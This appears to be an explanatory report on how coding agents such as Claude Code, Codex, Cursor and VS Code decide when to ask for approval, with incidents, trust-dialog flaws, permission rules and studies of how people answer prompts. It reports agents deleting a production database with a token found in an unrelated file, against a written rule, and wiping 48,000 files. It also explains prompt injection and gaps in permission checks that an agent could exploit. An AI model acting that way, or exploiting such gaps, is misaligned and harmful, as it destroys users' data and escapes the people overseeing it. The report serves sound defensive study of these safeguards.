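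The agent was doing a routine job in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for trying out changes. It found that some credentials did not match and tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a storage volume. This required an access token, a kind of password for software, and the agent found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, but the token also allowed its holder to delete production storage.

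This agent also had written rules. *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* (Chandler, 2026) describes an instruction not to run destructive or irreversible commands unless the user explicitly asked. The agent afterwards quoted a narrower rule about destructive Git commands. A person would probably see that this rule applied even more strongly to a database, but the agent drew that conclusion only after the deletion.

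The agent did not ask Crane first, and Railway's system carried out the request without a confirmation step. Crane does not say which approval setting Cursor was using, so it is unclear whether another setting would have produced a prompt. Even a prompt might not have been enough, because the request identified the volume by a code, and the user would have had to know that the code referred to live data.

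Railway employee Abdelwahab gives the company's version in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Abdelwahab and Crane agree that the agent found the token on the user's machine, that nobody had told it to delete a database, and that the deletion took effect at once. Crane complained that Railway offered no way to limit what a token could do, but Abdelwahab says that narrower tokens existed and that the page for creating them did not make the choice clear.

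Crane wrote the post before anyone knew whether the data could be recovered. The latest backup that PocketOS could reach was three months old, and its customers spent a Saturday meeting drivers whose bookings they could not see. Railway later recovered all the data because it had kept separate emergency backups, although the deletion had made the ordinary ones appear to be gone.

This accident combines two of the causes Anthropic identifies. The agent was overeager when it used a token meant for something else to delete something nobody had mentioned. It also wrote that it had assumed the deletion would affect only staging, which, if true, was an honest mistake.

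Railway's website already gave people 48 hours to undo a deletion, but its API, which the agent used, did not. After the accident, Railway extended the same delay to the API. Crane wanted services to go further and require a confirmation that an agent cannot complete itself, such as a reply to a text message. This check would work with any coding agent, regardless of how its approval prompts were set.

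### A mistake with little sign of overreach

A case from September 2026 looks more like a pure mistake, though the evidence is weaker. InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026) ("I broke something") retells it from a developer's Reddit post, which has since been removed. The developer had asked Claude Code to copy some files, correct and test the copies, and leave the originals alone. Ten such jobs went well. In the eleventh, the agent had to clear out and rebuild a test folder that contained 614 Windows folder links to the developer's real files.

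The agent followed the pointers and deleted about 48,000 working files in under two minutes. It also destroyed the Git history that could have restored them. The clean-up was part of the job, and the agent reported the damage straight away. An ordinary delete command doesn't show where a folder leads, so an approval prompt would have helped only if the developer had realised where these ones led.

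### Why outside text can act as an instruction

In all these accidents, the agent was trying to do its user's work. In a prompt injection attack, someone else puts instructions where the agent will read them. This works because the model receives the user's request and outside text in one stream.

A language model has no firm division between its instructions and the data it processes, because it produces its next step from the whole input. An ordinary program can keep the two separate. For example, a spreadsheet does not carry out a sentence typed into a cell. Message roles and training make a model less likely to follow a stray instruction in command output, but they don't rule it out.

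The model can't ignore everything that comes from outside, either. In the web shop, the agent relied on test output to fix the delivery code. It would also be right to follow a library's documentation on how to call a function, or a README's instructions for starting the test database. A planted instruction can look much like this legitimate guidance.

Wang and colleagues argue that automated checks cannot reliably tell the two apart, partly because users' requests are imprecise. "Fix this bug" does not specify which files, commands or websites the work should involve. A user may also ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which gives authority to whoever wrote the file. Wang and colleagues reviewed 59 academic papers and 21 commercial systems to argue for a greater role for people, but did not measure how reliable automated checks are. Resistance to injection varies greatly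 between models, and some blocked every attempt in a test published in August 2026.

The argument is stronger for written rules. A rule in CLAUDE.md against following instructions in web pages is only advice to the model, and a prompt injection is meant to make the model follow the attacker's instructions instead.

Zhong and colleagues found 21 reports of prompt injection, with the text planted in places such as project files, GitHub issues and web pages. The possible results included leaked secrets and lasting access to the user's computer. Some of the reports are researchers' demonstrations, so the count gives little idea of how often users face a real attack.

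Makers try to limit both the outside text that reaches the model and the actions that can follow. According to Anthropic's current documentation, Claude Code uses a separate model call to read most web pages and passes only that call's answer to the main model. In Copilot sessions, approving a web address lets the agent contact the site, and there is no separate prompt to review what comes back. Microsoft's security guide for VS Code advises users to treat returned content as data that cannot authorise unrelated actions, and to check the actual command, address or path in a prompt and not just the agent's explanation. A misled agent may sincerely give a wrong explanation.

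A harmful library can do damage without misleading the model. Its install or build script runs as an ordinary program and can read whatever the user's account and any sandbox allow. If the agent asked the shop's developer to approve `npm install` for such a library, the prompt would show only the familiar command.

### Asking whether to trust a project

Some project files can take effect before the model has read anything. A repository can contain settings for the harness, including hooks, which are commands that the harness runs automatically at certain moments. It can also define servers that give the model extra tools, and starting one means running a program. Approval prompts for the model's tool calls don't cover hooks or server launches, because the model never requests them.

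Coding tools therefore prompt users who open an unfamiliar folder to decide whether to trust the project as a whole. In VS Code this feature is called Workspace Trust. Microsoft recommends opening unfamiliar projects in Restricted Mode and checking their tasks, hooks and server commands before granting trust. This check matters because servers defined in a trusted project can start without another prompt.

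Claude Code shows a similar dialog when someone starts an interactive session in a folder they have not trusted before. It saves the answer for that folder, except in the user's home folder, where trust lasts only for the session. Servers defined in the project's `.mcp.json` file have their own approval prompt. According to Anthropic's documentation in August 2026, the trust check was off in non-interactive runs, which people use in scripts and automated jobs. Nobody is present to answer a prompt in these runs, so whoever sets up the job has to examine the project beforehand.

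The trust dialog protects users only if it appears before anything in the project takes effect. Two official advisories from 2026 describe faults in that part of Claude Code. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-33068* (2026), an entry in a public database of software faults, versions before 2.1.53 read the permission mode from settings files, including the project's own, before deciding whether to show the dialog. A hostile project could therefore affect whether the dialog appeared. The advisory rates the fault 7.7 out of 10, which is high severity.

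The other fault affected versions 2.1.63 to 2.1.83. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-40068*, published in May 2026, Claude Code used unchecked information stored in the project to decide whether the user already trusted the folder. A hostile project could therefore pass as a trusted one and run its hooks without the dialog. The user still had to download the project and start Claude Code inside it. Anthropic fixed the fault in version 2.1.84.

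In both cases, the harness relied on a project's files before the user had agreed to trust them. Neither fault involved the model, so even a model that resisted every injected instruction would not have protected users. They had to install the corrected version.

Workspace trust also has limits even when it works as designed. The user decides once whether to trust a project, often before knowing much about it, and that decision still applies after the files change. A colleague could add a new server definition to the shop's repository months later. Microsoft advises users to review such changes, including those that other people make. The decision also doesn't cover the web pages and issue comments that the agent may read while working on the project.

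If an agent does something unexpected, Microsoft advises users to stop the request, look for commands still running in the background, and find out which actions have already finished. Stopping the agent does not reverse completed actions. If a password or token may have leaked, the user needs to cancel it with the service that issued it, because resetting the agent's saved approvals does not invalidate it.

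## How products decide when to ask

After a user trusts a project, the harness must still decide whether to run each tool call, refuse it or show an approval prompt. There are two basic designs. In one, the decision depends on the type of action, so the harness can read a file without approval but needs permission to edit a file or run a command. In the other, commands run in a sandbox without approval, and a prompt appears only when a command needs something outside the sandbox.

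### Asking by type of action

In Manual mode, the type of action determines whether Claude Code asks for approval. Manual is one of six permission modes that Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* described in September 2026.

| Permission mode | What runs without an approval prompt |
|---|---|
| Manual | File reads and a built-in set of read-only commands |
| Accept edits | The same, plus file edits and common file commands such as `mv` and `rm` inside the working folder |
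| Plan | File reads, and commands that a model reviewer approves if auto mode is available |
| Auto | Nearly everything, subject to a model reviewer's checks |
| Don't ask | Read-only commands and actions the user has approved in advance; the harness refuses the rest |
| Bypass permissions | Nearly everything, with no reviewer |

Fixing the shop's delivery test took six tool calls: three runs of `npm test`, one file read, one edit and one install. In Manual mode, the read would run without a prompt, and the other five calls would each need approval. The developer could reduce the prompts to three by choosing "don't ask again" at the first test run.

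In manual mode, the harness prompts the user for approval if it can't fully parse a command or if the command is longer than 10,000 characters. It doesn't need to work out what the command will do. The drawback is that a routine test run produces the same kind of prompt as a script that wipes a folder.

Users switch modes with a key, a menu or a setting, and asking the model in the chat has no effect. Even bypass mode keeps a few prompts, such as the one before a command that would delete the whole home folder. By late November 2026, Anthropic let users turn that prompt off too.

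### Asking at the edge of a sandbox

With Codex's default settings, only one of the same six calls, the install, brings up a prompt. OpenAI's *Sandbox*, as of May 2026, gives two reasons for this design. The design reduces approval fatigue, because users no longer confirm every low-risk command. It also gives them a clearer basis for trust, because they rely on enforced limits as well as on the agent's intentions.

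A sandbox prompts for approval based on where an action reaches, which is only a rough guide to how harmful the action is. Codex can overwrite a day's uncommitted work in the project folder without asking, because that folder is inside the boundary. Git history has more protection. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the default sandbox makes the `.git` folder read-only, along with any `.codex` folder that holds the project's Codex settings. Committing writes to `.git`, so it should trigger a prompt. In a folder without version control, Codex recommends starting in read-only mode.

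The default limits are tighter on writing and network access than on reading. Duke University's *Introduction and Control Model* warned users in April 2026 that Codex could read almost anything on their computer, however they configured it. OpenAI's June documentation mentions restricted read access, so this may have changed. Cursor's agent can also read files outside the project by default, but since 1 October 2026 Cursor has offered a setting that makes it ask first. Such a setting might have stopped the PocketOS agent, which found its access token in a file unrelated to its task.

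Claude Code can combine the two designs. If the user turns on its sandbox and keeps the standard settings, most sandboxed shell commands run without a prompt even in Manual mode, while file edits still trigger a prompt.

### Two settings in Codex

In Codex, the sandbox mode setting controls what a command can reach, and the approval policy setting controls when the harness must ask the user for approval. The table shows what several combinations would mean for the web shop.

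| Sandbox mode | Approval policy | `npm test` | Installing the date library |
|---|---|---|---|
| `workspace-write` | `on-request` (the usual default) | Runs in the sandbox | Prompt |
| `workspace-write` | `untrusted` | Prompt | Prompt |
| `workspace-write` | `never` | Runs in the sandbox | Fails, because the network is off |
| `read-only` | `on-request` | Prompt | Prompt |
| `danger-full-access` | `never` | Runs without limits | Runs without limits |

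The third row shows why the settings are separate. A developer who leaves Codex working overnight can't answer prompts but may still want it confined to the project. The developer can turn off the prompts and keep the limits, in which case the install fails and the model has to find another solution with the tools it has. On a single scale from cautious to permissive, fewer prompts would always mean more access.

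The separation also helps when a container blocks the operating-system features that the Codex sandbox needs. In that case, OpenAI advises users to set up the container itself as the boundary and turn off the inner sandbox.

Another setting determines whether the user or a model reviewer answers the prompts. It does not change the sandbox, so actions inside the sandbox still run without review. The approval policy also has a detailed version that shows some kinds of prompt and automatically rejects others.

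Codex still decides whether to ask based on the type of action when a tool connects to outside services, because its sandbox doesn't cover those tools. It always requires approval for actions labelled as destructive. This works only if the tool's maker has labelled the action correctly.

### How the defaults changed in 2026

In March 2026, Claude Code still asked for approval before every file write and shell command by default. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) called this default "purposefully conservative". By the end of September, most new sessions started with a model reviewer instead of these prompts.

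| Date in 2026 | Change |
|---|---|
| 24 March | Anthropic releases auto mode as a preview on its Team plan |
| 22 May | Cursor 3.5 deprecates its Ask Every Time mode, and new users can no longer choose it |
| 29 May | Cursor 3.6 makes Auto-review the recommended default |
| 10 July | Auto mode becomes available to all Claude Code users |
| 14 August | Auto mode becomes Claude Code's default on the Pro, Max and Team plans |
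| 25 September | The default extends to interactive sessions that use other companies' cloud services or have telemetry off |
| 28 September | The default covers interactive terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan |
| November | VS Code still lists Manual permissions as its default |

The two September changes, listed in Anthropic's changelog, leave some sessions in Manual mode. Users who have chosen another default keep it. Organisations with Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the American health-privacy law, start in Manual, as do scripted runs from version 2.1.302 on.

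In its August announcement, Anthropic said that auto mode balanced users' wish not to be interrupted against the need to prevent harmful actions. It said that the agent could work alone for longer, and that the reviewer had matched or beaten manual approval on every safety measure tested. Anthropic ran or commissioned those tests. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

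Cursor calls Auto-review "the safest useful setup for most people". In this mode, actions the user has pre-approved on an allowlist run immediately, other shell commands run in a sandbox if possible, and a model reviewer checks the rest. For people who want predictable behaviour, Cursor recommends Allowlist mode, which has no reviewer. With an empty allowlist, it works like the old Ask Every Time mode.

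Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions* describes a similar option for VS Code, called Assisted permissions, in which a model assesses each call and the user gets a prompt for any it doesn't approve. The user has to select this option and confirm a warning that the model can make mistakes. Microsoft presents approval as protection against unwanted changes and prompt injection in tool results. Manual is the default, but sessions that VS Code's Agents window runs in a worktree (a second working copy of the repository) always use Allow all, which shows no prompts.

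### Four actions under the current settings

The next table shows how the products handle four ordinary actions by default, with Claude Code's Manual mode included for comparison. The entries apply when the user has saved no permission rules and has left VS Code's optional terminal sandbox off. "Unsettled" means that the maker's documentation doesn't give a definite answer.

| Action | Claude Code, auto | Claude Code, Manual | Codex | Cursor, Auto-review | VS Code, Manual |
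|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `git status`, which lists changed files | Runs | Runs | Runs in sandbox | Runs in sandbox | Unsettled; probably runs |
| `npm test` | Reviewer decides; should run | Prompt | Runs in sandbox | Runs in sandbox | Prompt |
| `npm install` with a new library | Unsettled; reviewer decides | Prompt | Prompt | Runs in sandbox | Prompt |
| `git push` to the team's server | Reviewer decides; normally runs | Prompt | Prompt | Unsettled | Prompt |

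VS Code runs common read-only commands without asking. `git status` is one, but Microsoft mentions it only as an example of a command the user can choose to allow.

According to Anthropic's published list, the reviewer normally allows the agent to install dependencies that the project has already declared. The date library is new, so that entry doesn't cover it. The reviewer normally blocks an install that bypasses a company's internal package registry, but the shop has no such registry. The outcome therefore depends on the model's judgement.

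A push to GitHub might work from inside Cursor's default sandbox, which can reach github.com. But the push also needs the user's login details, and the team's server may not be on github.com. If the push cannot run in the sandbox, the reviewer decides.

A mode's behaviour can change while its name stays the same. Before version 2.1.203 of Claude Code, the reviewer in auto mode blocked any direct push to the repository's default branch, which is usually main. From version 2.1.211, it normally allows a push to any branch of the repository, unless the branch's name indicates that pushing to it publishes to users or the content breaks another rule. A team that relied on the earlier block would now need its own permission rule to block these pushes.

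### Allow, ask and deny

Permission rules let users change these outcomes for particular actions. When the model requests a command in Claude Code, the harness checks the deny rules, then the ask rules, then the allow rules. The first matching rule determines the outcome. If no rule matches, the permission mode determines it.

A narrower rule has no priority over a broader one. Suppose the shop's developer denies `git push *`, where the asterisk stands for any text, and then allows `git push origin staging` as an exception. Claude Code still refuses the push to staging because it checks the deny rule first. To make the exception work, the developer would have to narrow the deny rule.

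Codex and VS Code also apply the strictest matching rule, but similar settings have different effects.

| Effect | Claude Code | Codex | VS Code terminal rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run without a prompt | `allow` | `allow` | `true` |
| Show a prompt | `ask` | `prompt` | `false` |
| Refuse | `deny` | `forbidden` | None, but a hook can refuse |

An "allow" rule grants more permission in Codex. According to OpenAI's documentation on rules, it lets a command run outside the sandbox as well as without a prompt, and "allow" is the default when a rule doesn't specify a decision. A Codex rule that allows `npm test` would therefore remove the sandbox's limits on a command that already ran without a prompt. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) gives examples of rules from the company's own configuration, such as allowing engineers' agents to view and list pull requests. These commands only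 read information but need the network.

In VS Code, setting `git push` to `false` makes the command require approval but doesn't block it. In Copilot sessions, a command that matches a `false` rule may still run without a prompt, because the harness can approve read-only or sandboxed commands before it checks the rules.

Claude Code's permission mode also affects which rules take effect. Deny rules apply in every mode. Allow rules make no difference in bypass mode, where almost everything runs anyway. In auto mode, the harness suspends allow rules broad enough to run any code, such as a rule allowing all Python commands, because they would let commands skip the reviewer. It restores them when the user leaves auto mode.

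### Exact commands and prefixes

A rule can cover one exact command or every command that starts the same way. In Claude Code, a rule for `npm test` covers only that exact command, while `npm test *` also covers it with any options added. Answering "don't ask again" saves the broader form.

A prefix that is too short can allow far more than the user intended. Anthropic recommends putting the asterisk after the word that determines what the program does. `git log *` allows only commands that show history, whereas `git *` also allows pushes and deletions. `devbox run` runs another command in a prepared environment, so a rule allowing everything that starts with it would also allow deletions. For programs like this that run other programs, Anthropic suggests a separate rule for each inner command, such as `devbox run npm test`.

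Claude Code also strips a short list of harmless wrappers from a command before comparing it with the rules, so a rule for `npm test *` still matches if the model puts a time limit in front.

### How long an approval lasts

An approval can apply once, for the session or permanently. VS Code offers all three, with Allow Once as the default. Approvals for reading and editing files are separate and can cover one file or, when offered, a whole folder. According to OpenAI, Codex users can approve an action once or approve that type of action for the session. They can also accept a suggested prefix as a saved rule.

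In Claude Code, the user can permanently approve a shell command for the current repository, but approval to edit files lasts only until the session ends.

VS Code saves a permanent terminal approval in the user's own settings, which apply to every project on that machine. If a developer chooses Always Allow for `npm test` in one project, VS Code will also run whatever test script the next project defines without asking, whereas Claude Code would ask again in the new project.

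Some Claude Code prompts offer only a one-time approval. Anthropic says the longer-lasting options appear only when the prompt can show everything they would allow.

### Commands with several parts

Models often join several commands on one line. For example, `npm test && git push` runs the tests and, if they pass, pushes the code. If the harness checked only the start of the line, a rule allowing `npm test` would also approve the push.

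VS Code therefore splits the line and checks each part. By default, the line runs without a prompt only if every part matches a `true` rule and no part matches a `false` rule. If the developer has allowed only `npm test`, they get a prompt because no rule allows `git push`. If they later allow `git push` as well, the whole line runs without a prompt.

In Claude Code, every part of a compound shell command must have permission, and a deny or ask rule applies to the whole line if it matches any part. When the user chooses "don't ask again", Claude Code saves a separate rule for each part that needed approval, up to five per line. For example, choosing it for `git status && npm test` saves a rule for `npm test`, which then applies whatever command comes before it.

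Microsoft warns that terminal auto-approval is a "best-effort convenience, not a security boundary". The harness may miss parts of a command line. It analyses zsh and fish commands with rules written for bash, so it can miss differences in syntax. Its detection of file writes is limited, and a disguised command can avoid a match. Microsoft recommends a sandbox or container where prompt injection is a concern.

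Anthropic similarly warns that a deny rule for reading a file stops Claude Code's file tools and recognised commands such as `cat`, but not a Python script that opens the file itself, because the file's name may never appear in the command. Deny rules work well against the commands a cooperative model usually writes, but the sandbox is better protection for anything that must stay secret.

### Approving a plan

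Plan mode in Claude Code moves the main decision earlier. The model reads the code, explores with shell commands and writes a plan, while the harness normally blocks edits. The user then approves the plan or sends it back with changes. For the shop, a plan might include "add a date library", which the developer could reject before the model writes any code that depends on it.

Approving the plan also changes the permission mode, which then determines which actions bring up a prompt. The user's options include starting the work in auto mode and approving each edit. The developer who read the plan and chose auto mode may see no prompt for the install, even if the model switches to a different library while working.

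Shift+Tab normally switches modes, but at the plan prompt it approves the plan, so Anthropic tells users to press Esc first if they want to leave. The model is instructed to plan without editing, but the harness doesn't block edits during planning in interactive terminal sessions where bypass mode is available.

Codex users can get a similar effect with the read-only sandbox, which lets them discuss a plan while edits still need approval.

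### Approving a site and its content

When an agent fetches a web page, the request can send private data to the site, and the page can contain a prompt injection. VS Code's Local harness has a separate approval for each risk, one for contacting the address and one for adding the page's content to the model's input. If the site is on the user's list of trusted domains, the agent can contact it without asking, but the user still has to review the content.

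This makes sense for a site such as a public forum, where the developer may trust the owners with a request but still want to check what strangers have posted. The second approval's usefulness depends on how carefully the user reads the page, though, and a planted sentence is hard to spot in a long page of documentation.

Microsoft has deprecated the Local harness and plans to remove it in February 2027. The Copilot harness that replaces it keeps only the first approval. Under that approval, permission for `https://example.com` doesn't cover its subdomains or the unencrypted `http` version.

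By default, Codex reduces the second risk by returning web search results from an index that OpenAI maintains instead of fetching live pages. OpenAI says this reduces exposure to injected text but still advises users to treat the results as untrusted.

### Hooks and mods

Some decisions are too specific for a pattern. The shop might want to allow only libraries from an approved list, which a rule that matches the text of commands would handle badly. A hook can enforce the list because it is an ordinary program that receives the details of the tool call and can apply any test its author writes.

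In Claude Code, a PreToolUse hook runs before the approval prompt. It can block a tool call, force a prompt or let the call proceed without one. A hook's refusal overrides an allow rule, but its approval doesn't override a deny or ask rule. A team can therefore allow all shell commands and use a hook to reject a few. In VS Code, a hook can refuse a command, which a terminal rule can't do. Microsoft warns that hooks written for the Local harness may not work in the Copilot harness without changes, because the tool names and the expected output differ.

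On 1 October 2026, Anthropic also added mods to Claude Code, a kind of plugin that can change the harness more deeply. A mod can answer permission checks after the hooks have run. If a machine has administrator's settings or a Team or Enterprise login, deny rules hold against mods by default. Otherwise, a mod can approve a call that a deny rule refuses. The model can write mods too, and since 9 November these turn on in auto mode without asking the user.

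### What a project's settings may change

Claude Code applies the deny and ask rules in a project's own settings immediately, because they can only make the harness stricter. It applies the project's allow rules only after the user accepts the trust dialog, which lists them.

Even in a trusted project, the project's settings file can't turn on auto mode or bypass mode. The user has to choose those in personal settings or at launch. The file can start a terminal session in Manual, plan or accept-edits mode, but conversations started in Anthropic's VS Code extension don't take their starting mode from the project.

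Other products set different limits on what a project's files can allow. In Cursor, a project's `sandbox.json` can open extra network addresses and folders, and it takes priority over the user's own file, though it can't weaken a team administrator's policy or Cursor's built-in protections. The shop's developer therefore has good reason to read that file in an unfamiliar repository. For local Copilot sessions, VS Code syncs terminal and web approvals with the user's settings but not with the project's workspace settings.

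The agent could also try to loosen its own limits by editing the settings files. Codex makes its `.codex` folder read-only, and Cursor protects its sensitive configuration files. Claude Code automatically approves edits to its main settings folder only in bypass mode and in planning sessions where bypass is available. In auto mode, it sends these edits to the model reviewer.

### Administrators' controls

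Organisations can set rules that individual developers can't remove. In Claude Code, no other setting or launch option can override an administrator's permission rule. Administrators can also turn off auto mode or bypass mode, or make the harness ignore every permission rule except their own.

OpenAI publishes part of the configuration it uses for its own staff. Its requirements permit only the read-only and workspace-write sandbox modes, so employees can't give Codex full access to their machines. The network policy allows expected addresses, blocks a public text-sharing site and requires approval for unfamiliar addresses. OpenAI also records approval decisions and tool results, which its security team uses to investigate alerts.

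Cursor lets administrators choose which modes their teams may use and set the sandbox's network rules. If they define a team configuration for Auto-review, Cursor ignores the instructions in users' and projects' files.

In June 2026, GitHub's *Enterprise-managed settings now support bypass permission controls* announced a setting that stops users of VS Code and Copilot's command-line tool from automatically skipping approval prompts. Administrators can also choose the starting permission level for Copilot sessions in VS Code, but users can switch to any other level the organisation allows. VS Code can also run Claude and Codex sessions, but disables them when an organisation's Copilot settings apply.

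To keep Claude Code from reading a file, an administrator needs a deny rule to block the built-in Read tool and the sandbox to block programs that open the file indirectly. Users can't override the deny rule, but according to a University of Vermont guide from August 2026, their own settings could widen the sandbox's read access because permission to read took priority over a ban. On 29 September, Anthropic stopped project settings from restoring access to files that an administrator had blocked. An administrator protecting a folder of customer records should still test whether a developer's personal settings can restore access to it.

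## How people respond to approval prompts

An approval prompt protects the user only if the user refuses bad requests, and people refuse very few requests. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Code users accepted 93% of prompts, and in August it put the figure at 97%. But users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented.

The fall in refusals from 7% to 3% has several possible explanations. People may have been reading less closely, or newer models may have made fewer requests worth refusing. The group of people still answering prompts may also have changed, because auto mode had been open to all users since July.

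Many users had also reduced the number of prompts they saw by writing allow rules. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written their own allow rule for shell commands, and that share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Anthropic says that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% allowed an interpreter such as Python or Node, which can run almost any program the model writes. It is unclear whether these are shares of all active users or only of those with a rule. If they are shares of all active users, nearly everyone who wrote a rule wrote one this broad. If not, about a quarter of active users had such a rule.

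Sixty-two percent of users had at some point used bypass mode or chosen "don't ask again" for a shell command, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. The 97% figure therefore covers only the prompts that remained after people had switched many off.

### Why a high approval rate proves little

Anthropic takes the 97% approval rate as a sign that many users click through by reflex, though it accepts that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. The rate alone doesn't show whether a user is careful. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 10 are dangerous. A user who reads everything and refuses only the ten dangerous requests still approves 99%, which is more than 97%. A user who notices only one of the ten approves 99.9%, and a user who never reads the prompts approves all of them.

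Anthropic doesn't give the real share of dangerous requests in Claude Code, but its *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives a rough idea of how rare they might be. A model graded nearly a million tool calls from customers of the company's public API and judged 0.8% to be irreversible. About half of the calls in the sample came from software engineering, and the sample was not limited to actions that would trigger an approval prompt.

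Refusals are just as hard to interpret, so the 3% figure doesn't measure how often people caught something dangerous. The web shop's developer might refuse the date library because it is unsafe, or only because they prefer JavaScript's built-in functions.

The 39% for plans shows that users don't approve everything. But a plan contains many choices a user might dislike, and rejecting it is the normal way to ask for a better one, so even a careful user would probably refuse far fewer commands than plans. To find out whether people notice dangerous requests, a researcher has to know in advance which requests are dangerous.

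### One dangerous prompt among many

Anthropic tested whether people approve dangerous commands, using 1,053 paid professional testers hired through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers worked in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one approval prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer. The dangerous command did not run even if the tester approved it. Anthropic compared the answers with the decisions of auto mode's model reviewer on the same commands.

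People refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and the reviewer blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports how many commands only one of them stopped, so the other figures in the table can be calculated by subtraction.

| | Reviewer blocked | Reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The miss rate was therefore 86% for people and 11% for the reviewer. People caught only six of the 116 commands that the reviewer missed, so requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for the reviewer alone.

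People refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the reviewer's refusal rate stayed flat. Fatigue is only part of the problem, because even early in a session about five in six testers approved the dangerous command. Showing fewer prompts might bring refusals back to 17%, but these figures don't suggest they would rise much higher.

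Readers have good reasons to be cautious about the comparison. Anthropic makes the reviewer and published the results in its announcement that auto mode would become the default. An outside vendor recorded the testers' answers, but the announcement doesn't list the dangerous commands, so readers can't judge how obvious they were or how well they suited the reviewer.

The testers also had nothing of their own to lose in a practice project, so they may have spent less time looking at a command to delete a database than a developer would if the database were theirs. However, knowing about the evaluation could have made them more careful. It is hard to say which effect was stronger.

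The experiment didn't measure false alarms either. A reviewer that blocked every command would have scored 100%, as would a tester who refused every prompt. The results therefore don't show how much harmless work the reviewer, which scored 89%, would also have blocked.

For these reasons, 13.6% is a poor estimate of how often developers catch dangerous commands in their own work. But the reviewer stopped more than six times as many commands as the people did, and the use of a practice project is unlikely to explain the whole difference. The experiment is good evidence that people often approve a clearly dangerous command when it appears in a long series of prompts.

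### Habituation

Security researchers studied habituation, in which people respond less and less to something that keeps recurring, long before coding agents existed. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) summarises research on browser warnings and other security dialogs, which found that repeated exposure can reduce attention and that how a warning is presented affects how people respond. A 2015 brain-imaging study by Anderson and colleagues found less habituation when warnings changed their appearance. Studies of Android phones found that people paid limited attention to permission requests and often didn't understand them.

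Users probably become habituated to approval prompts more easily than to browser warnings. A browser warning appears because something is unusual, while a coding agent in a mode such as Claude Code's Manual asks for approval even for ordinary test runs and edits. Nearly all of the actions it asks about are harmless, so approving without reading is almost always quicker and seldom causes a problem.

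A similar change may occur when people review agents' finished code. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from coding agents on GitHub. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. The reviewers also wrote fewer comments on specific lines of code, and the number of words in these comments fell by more than a quarter between their earliest and latest reviews.

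In the same repositories, approval of pull requests written by people fell from 37.8% in January 2025 to 29.1% in June, so the reviewers hadn't become more lenient with everyone. The agents' pull requests hadn't become smaller either. Yu and colleagues conclude that habituation fits the evidence better than earned trust, because a reviewer with good reason to trust an agent would approve more but inspect just as closely.

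Better code would also lead to more approvals and fewer comments, which weakens that argument. Reviewers comment mainly when they find something to change. All the agents received updates during 2025, and the researchers had no measure of code quality. They acknowledge that if the code improved, the rise in approvals would be rational. Among individual reviewers, 52% became more approving, 28% became less approving and the rest stayed the same.

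### What experienced users do instead

Habituation isn't the only way people's behaviour changes with experience. In its February 2026 study of Claude Code, Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of them. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. They stopped it in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions. (A turn here runs from the moment Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.)

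According to Anthropic, people change how they supervise as they gain experience. New users approve each action beforehand and so have little need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. If this is right, people can approve more actions automatically without necessarily reducing oversight.

The data fit this explanation but don't prove it. People who reach 750 sessions may have been more confident from the start than those who gave up earlier. Turns without prompts may also last longer, leaving more time for an interruption even if the user is no more watchful. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that even experienced users let more than 90% of turns run without interrupting.

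Interruptions also serve a different purpose from approval. The two most common reasons for interrupting concerned getting the task done: the agent needed missing technical context or a correction (32%), or it was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Interrupting is also of little use against a fast, irreversible action. The agent that destroyed PocketOS's database took nine seconds, and a user watching the screen might have understood the command only after it had finished.

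### What developers say about their own decisions

Usage data show what people clicked, but not why. Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 about how they understood agents' actions and responded to permission requests. They used the answers to write a survey, which 115 other practitioners completed. The table shows some of the answers from the 107 who responded to the questions about permissions and oversight. Respondents could choose more than one answer, so the percentages can add up to more than 100.

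| Response to permission requests | Share of 107 |
|---|---|
| Read requests carefully | 47.7% |
| Skim them | 33.6% |
| Approve by default | 20.6% |
| Have become less careful over time | 33.6% |
| Check write, delete or privilege requests more carefully | 76.6% |
| Check unexpected requests more carefully | 63.6% |

The interviews help explain why attention drops. One participant said that approving requests carefully defeated the purpose of working faster, because "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Another worried about permissions at first, then noticed that the requests were all similar and "stopped caring". A third said they almost gave up reviewing under a three-hour deadline.

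In the survey, 61.7% of practitioners said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data, and 56.1% said the same of administrator access to the machine. 98.1% were more willing to grant read-only access than other kinds, and more than four in five were more willing to approve actions in an isolated environment or with clearly limited scope.

Survey respondents described themselves as much more careful than the testers in Anthropic's experiment were. Nearly half of the respondents said they read requests carefully, and 70.1% said they paid close attention to permissions, yet only about one tester in seven noticed a clearly dangerous command. The groups and settings differ, so some of the gap may reflect a real difference in care. But people tend to overestimate how careful they are, and Salerno and colleagues think even the share who admit to becoming less careful is probably too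 low. They recruited through professional contacts and social media, which may have attracted people with strong opinions about permissions.

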